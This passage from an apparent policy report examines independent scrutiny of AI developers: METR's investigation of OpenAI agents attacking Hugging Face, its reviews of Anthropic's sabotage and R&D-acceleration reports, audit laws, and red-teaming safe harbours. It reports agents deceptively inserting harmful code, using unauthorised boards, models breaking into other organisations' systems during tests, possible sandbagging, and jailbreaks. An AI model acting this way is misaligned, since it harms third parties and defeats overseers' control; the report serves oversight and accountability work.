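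The investigators also tested whether the larger set was complete. They picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of it. This is a practical way to partly address the completeness problem, because the two sets of records describe the same events and a company that hid transcripts would also have to hide the matching messages. The check can't reveal an incident if the company provides neither the transcripts nor the messages.

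#### Using AI to read the evidence

Three people could not have read all the transcripts themselves. Even at 12 hours a day each, they would have had about ten minutes per transcript, and many transcripts ran to several million tokens (the pieces of text that models process). A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free access. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check thoroughly. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's attempt to insert harmful code under an innocent-looking label, but didn't make clear that the attempt was malicious and deceptive. METR thought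 a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying to them, but they were not confident they would have caught it if it had. A model from another developer would have been a better choice in this respect, although OpenAI might have been reluctant to send it the transcripts.

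These problems probably make the stories about particular agents less reliable than the rough numbers of agents and messages. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) described a "sprawling hierarchy" in which a new boss assigned jobs across the swarm. METR had warned that its AI analysts may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. The analysts may also have made the agents' deception look more innocent than it was.

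#### Questions the investigators could not pursue

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six closely matched questions METR had earlier proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misconduct. The agreement excluded several questions that a regulator or a customer would want answered:

- Was the attack part of a wider pattern?
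- Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances?
- How did the behaviour arise in training, and how could OpenAI correct it?
- How well did the safeguards work, and how far did the security breach extend?
- Were OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies any good?

There was good reason to ask about a wider pattern. OpenAI has said its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July, when the agreed period ended.

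The question about training would have required much deeper access. METR has suggested that investigators should be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A more thorough inquiry would also remove parts of the data to study how they influenced the behaviour. At OpenAI, investigators could not even run new prompts on the research model that accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

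OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR said it knew of no other important redaction that the text doesn't mention. Readers can therefore be fairly confident about what is missing, but they can't use the missing material to look for a cause.

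METR reposted the report on LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, and one commenter there blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted a neutral body with the kind of access America's National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. METR praised OpenAI for inviting outsiders in while OpenAI's own investigation was still under way, and for sharing more data when they asked.

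OpenAI drew on the investigators' work for its own report on the attack. Because the remedies were out of scope, METR gave no opinion on whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

### Checking Anthropic's risk reports

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is low. METR reviews these reports and judges whether the evidence supports that argument. It usually sees material that Anthropic has left out of the public version.

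The first of these reviews came out in October 2025 and covered Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, meaning a model secretly working against the people using it. METR (2025) read drafts with and without the redactions, which it needed to do to judge them, and then obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. It concluded that Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version accurately marked them.

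The review also changed what Anthropic did. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a LessWrong post, quotes Anthropic as saying that one issue "became clear only in response to questions from METR" and reports that, according to Anthropic, working with METR helped it make some changes to its practices sooner. METR had interviewed an Anthropic employee to verify many of the company's claims. This is the clearest example so far of a company crediting an outside reviewer with a change, though questions and conversation contributed as much as documents did.

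In March 2026, METR reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with an unredacted copy. It thought Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly but could improve the report with more analysis in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). METR published reviews of two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public version.

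METR was much more critical in May. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Opus 4.6 already scored near the top on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer show how capable it was. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic argued from the survey that the model could not easily do the job of the company's most junior researchers, and that the risk was therefore very low in every field.

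METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic had not shown it. The survey covered only 16 people, its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also pointed out a gap in the reasoning, because AI could greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, long before it could do all of the work.

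METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the evidence in the report. It was persuaded by evidence from outside Anthropic, namely its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field. Inside access helped METR judge the quality of Anthropic's argument more than it helped establish how dangerous the model was.

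METR again expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines METR had already reviewed. It also recommended larger surveys with more precise answers, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that might give earlier warning.

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, published in August. Its 20 October review covered misalignment in high-stakes settings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, seems to summarize that review under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". On 5 November, METR returned to automated research. It had compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

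### How much AI is speeding up Anthropic

METR made that criticism on the same day it published its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and the test results of unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR concluded that by October, Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times possible.

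Part of the estimate came from an index that combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. On a simple reading, if the rate of improvement had gone from 1 to 2, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI.

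Outsiders could not have made METR's estimate from public models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that METR's figures included unreleased systems known as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR said its own was higher because it had data on newer models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that someone with only the public models could explain the trend as a single jump at the release of Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The internal models made that explanation much harder to defend.

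The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is weak evidence that access mattered, since 1.7 lies well inside METR's confidence interval. The reviewers' apparent surprise is better evidence. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Access to staff produced weaker evidence. In informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR gave these answers very little weight, because employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. An outsider with only the poll results could have published a much higher number than METR did.

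METR had doubts about the test scores too. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also reports some disagreement within METR's team.

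Anthropic's redactions to this assessment covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to thezvi, so other researchers can't test the conclusion METR trusted least.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he still defended the redactions and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is weaker confirmation because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and a finding of rapid progress could attract investors even as it alarmed others.

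McCandlish also said that the assessment began well before Anthropic's programme of embedded evaluators and was separate from it. The broad redaction right in this case is therefore more likely to have come from an older agreement, and the assessment is not a result of METR's six-person team at Anthropic.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's doubling refers to how fast the models improved, measured two months later, and part of it came from causes other than AI. The two statements could therefore both be true. METR's direct comparison of the public report with the private one is stronger evidence of understatement.

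Anthropic had not announced a change of course when METR's assessment appeared. McCandlish promised a report with the company's analysis, its position under its Responsible Scaling Policy (its rules for managing risks as its models improve) and new safety and security measures. Cotra had already said that, from her reading, Anthropic seemed to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders will be able to check whether the report addresses that claim.

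### The missing comparison

None of these reviews had a comparison group. METR did not ask a second team to answer the same questions using only public evidence, so nobody knows how much each conclusion depended on inside access. It is also unknown what the companies would have changed without a reviewer, since their own staff might have found the same problems. Anthropic's remark about METR's questions in 2025 is useful because it at least identifies something its staff had missed.

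It would be fairly easy to test directly whether inside access is useful. Before sharing its files, a company could have two teams write down their conclusions and confidence based on public evidence. One team would then get inside access, and both would answer again. If the team with access changed its mind about the level of risk, the access would have been useful for that question. If it only became better at explaining the same answer, the company might do more good by sharing other files.

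METR carried out or led all of these reviews, and some of the same people took part in more than one. If they share a mistaken assumption about how AI systems become dangerous, they could repeat it at each company. A second team would also help with this problem, which more access can't solve. Having one organization so involved in the reviews also makes METR a target. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its systems. It believed that they had reached no sensitive information.

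METR's next investigation may allow a rough comparison. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of four incidents in which its models attacked real organisations during tests. Anthropic had already published its own account. In the earliest incident, in January, an unfinished version of Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's computer. Anthropic found that the model considered in only 1% of its blocks of reasoning that the machine might belong to an unrelated party, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. The model never gave that as the likely explanation when Anthropic questioned it later. Anthropic was less concerned about this incident than about the other three, partly because the model had first tried eight times to leave the task.

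If METR gets the full transcripts, it can count those passages itself and judge whether Anthropic's milder view of the incident is fair. Readers will then have METR's account of the incident as well as Anthropic's earlier one.

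## When law, regulators or independent researchers bypass the company's choice

METR and the other reviewers with inside access all needed a company's agreement, but some outsiders don't. A regulator can demand documents under a statute, a court can order a company to give evidence to its opponent, and anyone with an account can test the public product. These outsiders differ widely in what they can see and in the rules that protect the secrets they learn.

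### The European Commission's right of access

The European Commission has one of the broadest legal powers to examine a closed model. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act (2024) lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks. The office may do this to check whether the developer is obeying the Act, if the documents it has requested don't settle the question. It may also investigate systemic risks, which are roughly the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. An alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt a systemic-risk investigation.

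The AI Office can begin with a "structured dialogue" about the company's own tests and safeguards. The Commission can then request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must state its reasons and set a deadline. It may appoint experts to do the work. They must be independent of AI developers, and the company has no say in who is chosen. Article 92 doesn't mention fine-tuning or activations. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to cover both, but a company could dispute that.

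The EU AI Act gives regulators access to most of the details OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report. Developers must keep records of a model's architecture, number of parameters, training data, computing power and energy use, and give them to the AI Office on request. The public gets only a summary of the training content.

Article 78 requires the Commission, and anyone else who helps apply the Act, to protect trade secrets and source code. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and must store it securely and delete it when they have finished. Article 92 doesn't oblige the Commission to publish its findings, so the public could learn less from a compulsory evaluation than from one of METR's voluntary reviews. But the Commission can use its findings to require new safeguards or restrict a model's sale. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or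 €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has been able to use these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. Evaluations can stay confidential, so the Commission may have carried one out even if none has been published.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, lets them choose their own evaluators. Signatories agree to bring in qualified outside evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similarly safe to one they have already assessed or they searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception is reasonable in such a small field, but the company decides who counts as suitable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code. Meta refused, but the Commission can still evaluate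 its models under Article 92 of the Act.

### Audits under American state law

Illinois is the first American state to require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, it requires a yearly audit of any company that has more than $500 million in annual revenue and has trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

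Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, the developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". If the phrase means only shares or similar holdings, Accenture could probably audit Anthropic despite their business partnership, but a broader reading would rule it out.

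The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the safety documents the developer publishes. To protect its secrets, the developer can make the auditor read files on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

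State officials receive the redacted copy too. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full report, although the developer must keep it while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. The Senate version exempts any unredacted report held by officials from public-records requests, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to obtain some. The attorney general could presumably demand an unredacted report in a lawsuit.

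The audit also has a narrower purpose than METR's reviews. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own safety framework. If a framework promises a hundred-question biology test before each release, an auditor could confirm that the company ran the test without asking whether the model deliberately underperformed. But the report must assess the company's internal controls, which could reveal that nobody in charge of safety has the authority to stop a release.

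The maximum penalty under the Illinois law is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's ceiling is 3% of annual revenue, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. A large developer could afford the Illinois penalty, so the embarrassment of a bad report or a public lawsuit may give it more reason to comply.

**California** has chosen to regulate auditors before requiring audits. The governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). It gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop a system for designating "independent verification organisations". These organisations may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but may not depend on them operationally. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation over conflicts of interest, poor cybersecurity or misleading reports.

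No company has to hire one of these organisations, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the system voluntary. The main incentive to take part is that if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. The organisations must report yearly to the state on their methods and funding, but the law doesn't require them to publish what they found at any company.

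A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. SB 813 uses the term "covered AI audit" for checks on the controls a company needs in order to comply with state law. If AB 1405 defines the term in the same way, research on whether a model might scheme could fall outside the definition.

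AB 1405 became weaker on its way through the legislature. Summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that an earlier version required a 12-month wait between working for a company and auditing it, in either order. The summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit. An auditor could apparently join the company soon after the audit ended, although a separate rule bars auditors whose interests or relationships would impair their independence.

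**New York** dropped the audit requirement from its RAISE Act. As introduced, the bill would have made large developers hire auditors and report to the attorney general every year, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Every three months, large developers must send this office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which they can do confidentially, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

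The quarterly summaries cover a subject that outsiders can hardly study from the public product, but the developer writes them. The office can issue rules requiring more reporting. It has not opened yet, but based on the department's reputation, lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect it to examine AI developers much as the department examines financial firms for cybersecurity, with detailed document requests.

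| Law | Who picks the outsider | What the outsider may see | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission | The model, and source code if needed | Whatever the Commission chooses, without trade secrets |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Materials reasonably necessary to check compliance | A summary and a redacted report |
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | Whatever the two agree | No required report on the developer |
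| California AB 1405 | The developer | The law's summary sets no right of access | A register of auditors |
| New York RAISE Act | No auditor; a state office receives reports | Summaries and incident reports written by the developer | The developer's redacted documents, and yearly anonymised incident data from 2028 |

SB 53, California's earlier law on frontier models, makes large developers explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, as the RAISE Act does. It doesn't require an audit either, so a company could presumably comply by describing a very modest arrangement.

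### Inquiries and lawsuits

Investigators who can issue legal demands can require a company to hand over information even without a law that mandates audits. In September 2026, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can issue civil investigative demands, which require a company to produce documents, answer questions in writing and give testimony. If the company refuses, the FTC can ask a court to enforce the demand.

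The FTC's main concern in consumer protection is unfair or deceptive conduct. If a company advertises that its filters stop nearly all requests about weapons, the FTC could ask for the tests behind the claim, including the ones that went badly. It generally can't publish trade secrets it obtains, so the public may see only a complaint, a settlement or a general report. The agency's lawyers would need technical help to judge whether the tests were sound.

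California went further by suing OpenAI. According to ITPro, Attorney General Rob Bonta said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. California still has to prove these allegations, which concern the questions that OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded, such as whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

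In an American lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. California could ask for incident records, internal messages and the results of OpenAI's own investigation. It could question an engineer without OpenAI's prior approval, though OpenAI's lawyers would attend. OpenAI could still withhold privileged legal advice and object to irrelevant or overly broad requests.

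A company usually can't withhold information from a court case just because it is a trade secret, since a judge can issue a protective order that limits who may read it and for what purpose. In November 2025, for example, a magistrate judge in the copyright case brought by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The order gave them to the newspapers' side for use in the case, but did not make them public.

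Still, a lawsuit is a poor substitute for routine scrutiny. It begins after something has gone wrong, can last for years, and covers only facts relevant to the claims. The parties may settle before trial and keep much of the evidence confidential. Employees who expect a lawsuit may be more careful about what they write down, which would make internal records less useful to later evaluators.

### Government institutes and voluntary promises

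Government evaluators mostly have no right to demand access to models. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test unreleased models because companies let them. Latham & Watkins report that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 setting up a government review of new frontier models, but this review is also voluntary.

UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows what this arrangement can and can't achieve. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed the final version blocked every verified serious cyber jailbreak. UK AISI could not properly test the final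 version, but OpenAI released the model anyway, as it was entitled to do.

The institute's work was useful because it alerted OpenAI to a serious fault before the launch. But nobody independent of OpenAI's own testing programme had verified the fix, so customers had to take the company's word for it. The Alignment Research Center had faced a similar problem three years earlier, when OpenAI released a stronger version of GPT-4 than the one the center had tested. Barring companies from releasing a model until the evaluator has retested any fix would address this directly, though it would cause some delay.

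Governments don't all get equal access either. Transformer reports that Anthropic limited its Mythos model to American organisations and UK AISI, which worried central banks and intelligence agencies elsewhere. Even CISA, the main American civilian cybersecurity agency, reportedly lacked access. Government scrutiny is also vulnerable to political turnover. The Commerce Department reportedly dropped its choice to direct CAISI, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, while he was preparing to start.

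The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 also depends on goodwill. It asks the six signatories to work with an outside auditor, maintain internal safety controls and make a board committee responsible for oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It may have had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its four assessors. The agreements with the assessors were also politically useful to OpenAI that week, because California had just sued it.

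In 2023, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies, including one to let outsiders test their models before release. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little above half, and 11 of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights from theft.

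A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, but a company may guard its weights well without describing how. So the study is stronger evidence of poor disclosure than of broken promises. Either way, a promise that outsiders can't check gives them little assurance. The accord could avoid this problem if each company published its auditor's name and the audit's scope and terms every year.

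A voluntary promise can gain some legal force if a company makes false claims about it. The Illinois law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with a company's own framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The FTC could treat it as deception if a company falsely claims to have completed an independent audit, but neither rule helps if the company says nothing.

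### How much confidence an audit provides

Two companies could both claim to have had an independent audit after very different amounts of scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear. These levels measure how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions, whereas Charnock and colleagues' three access levels describe what an evaluator receives.

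- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly speak about one particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
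- **AAL-3** takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted. It isn't yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company. This isn't feasible yet either.

In the biology example, an AAL-1 auditor might test the model and accept the company's statement that customers will get the same version. An AAL-2 auditor could check that statement against internal records and interview the people who prepared the release. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to rule out that the company had forged those records or was hiding a more dangerous model, which requires solving the completeness problem.

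The levels would be useful in law, because a statute could require AAL-2 instead of "all materials reasonably necessary". But the audit's scope would have to appear alongside the level, because a company might advertise an AAL-2 audit of its data security to customers who assume that the auditor examined the model for deception.

An Illinois audit could satisfy the law for a year, even if the developer replaced the model a month later. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds, and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. They would combine periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as management, with new reviews after major releases or incidents and automated monitoring of the rest.

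Customers could demand such audits before lawmakers do. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require them when buying AI for health or defence. They also want governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry explicit cover. An insurer that had to pay for accidents would have a strong reason to ask for a good audit and could refuse cover to a company that picked a weak auditor.

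### Bank examiners and financial auditors

An embedded evaluator somewhat resembles the federal examiners who work on site at the largest American banks throughout the year, reading internal records and questioning staff. But the government sends the bank examiners, whereas an embedded evaluator is there because the AI company agreed to it.

| Reviewer | Who appoints | Who pays | Who sees the full findings | To whom the reviewer is liable |
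|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank examiner | A government agency | Largely the banks, through charges the agency sets | The agency and the bank | Hardly anyone outside government |
| Financial auditor | The company's audit committee | The company | The company; the public gets an opinion on the accounts | The company, regulators and, in some cases, investors |
| Illinois AI auditor | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer under its contract; the Act sets no penalty for auditors |
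| Embedded evaluator | The developer | The developer, donors or the evaluator itself | The evaluator and usually the developer | Mainly the developer, under contract |

A bank can't refuse an examiner or choose a different one without changing its regulator, so the fees it pays don't give it the influence that an AI company might gain by paying an evaluator. Federal law also largely addresses two concerns that AI companies have. Officials who disclose trade secrets without authority commit a crime, and a bank that shows legally privileged papers to its federal regulator keeps the privilege against everyone else. A similar privilege rule for AI would let evaluators read a company's privileged account of an incident without exposing it to plaintiffs. Congress would probably have to limit the rule to government evaluators or private ones acting for a regulator.

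The main drawback is that examination reports are confidential, and even the bank generally may not publish them. Depositors are supposed to trust the regulator to act, but that trust can be misplaced. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Unlike a bank supervisor, METR can't force Anthropic to fix anything, but it can tell the public when it disagrees with the company.

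The Illinois auditor is much closer to a financial auditor, whom the company also hires and pays. But after the Enron scandal, Congress banned auditors of public companies from selling those clients many kinds of consulting. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can punish them. Investors can sometimes sue an auditor over false accounts. Illinois has no equivalent of the consulting ban or the inspections, and its law gives the public no right to sue.

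Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need final government approval. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for the least demanding auditor. California's power to suspend a verification organisation is a partial version of such oversight, but it has little effect while companies can operate without a designated auditor.

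An evaluator who could be sued for missing a danger would work more carefully, but might also avoid difficult questions or fill the report with qualifications. Small non-profits such as METR could not pay the damages from a catastrophe and might leave the field to large consulting firms. Holding evaluators liable for dishonesty and gross carelessness, but not for reasonable mistakes, would preserve much of the incentive to be careful without driving small non-profits out.

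Financial auditors and bank examiners could not do their jobs without fixed standards, such as accounting rules and minimum capital requirements. There is no agreed amount of deception or biological knowledge that makes an AI model unsafe. Until there is, an AI auditor can reliably check whether a company kept its promises, but must rely on expert judgement to decide whether those promises were adequate.

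### Researchers nobody selected

Researchers without any agreement or legal power can still test the public product. They usually have only black-box access with the safety filters on, so they can often find a fault but rarely identify its cause. They are also numerous and varied, so someone who speaks Yoruba or works in a housing charity may notice a failure that no contracted evaluator was looking for.

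The open letter of March 2024 asked companies to protect such researchers. The proposal behind it, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), describes a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, companies would promise not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow rules on reporting what they find. Under the technical one, companies would not suspend those people's accounts. A company could let universities or another trusted body vouch for researchers, or offer an independent appeal against suspensions, so that it does not decide alone who qualifies.

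The legal promise matters because American laws against unauthorised computer access and bypassing digital locks are broad enough to frighten researchers. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt AI safety research from the law on digital locks, after the Copyright Office advised that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from the companies' control of their platforms. If that is right, changing the law would not be enough, and the technical safe harbour matters more than the legal promise.

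The EU's code already gives independent evaluators limited protection. Signatories agree not to retaliate against them for testing models or publishing findings, provided the evaluators do not disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public. Signatories also may not delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would greatly increase the danger. Transluce's terms at OpenAI set no such deadline. The code protects evaluators given access by the company, but it is much less clear whether it protects an outsider with an ordinary account.

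Researchers also need somewhere to send their findings. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and many of the same colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, broad disclosure programmes at each company, and a central body that passes each report to every developer affected by the flaw. Software security has worked roughly this way for decades. A central body would be especially useful for jailbreaks, because a prompt that works on one company's model often works on others.

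Companies have a serious objection to a safe harbour because a careful researcher's prompts can look identical to a criminal's. A person who extracts instructions for a toxin could claim to have been testing the filters. It would help to require researchers to register beforehand and to report what they find privately and quickly. Requiring both would exclude some people who find a fault by accident, so a company might ask only for the report when the test involved nothing dangerous. Brundage and colleagues similarly want safe harbours to depend on good practice and to avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody is held responsible for harm that the research causes.

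A second objection is that sorting through reports takes too much work. Many would describe a single bad answer that nobody can reproduce, and AI tools make it easy to send thousands. Companies therefore tend to prefer bounties, which pay for specified faults. OpenAI, for example, offered one when it released GPT-5.5, for universal jailbreaks that defeat the model's biology safeguards. A bounty gives researchers money and a clear target, but the company chooses the target. Someone who finds that the same model gives worse advice to tenants than to landlords would need a broader reporting programme.
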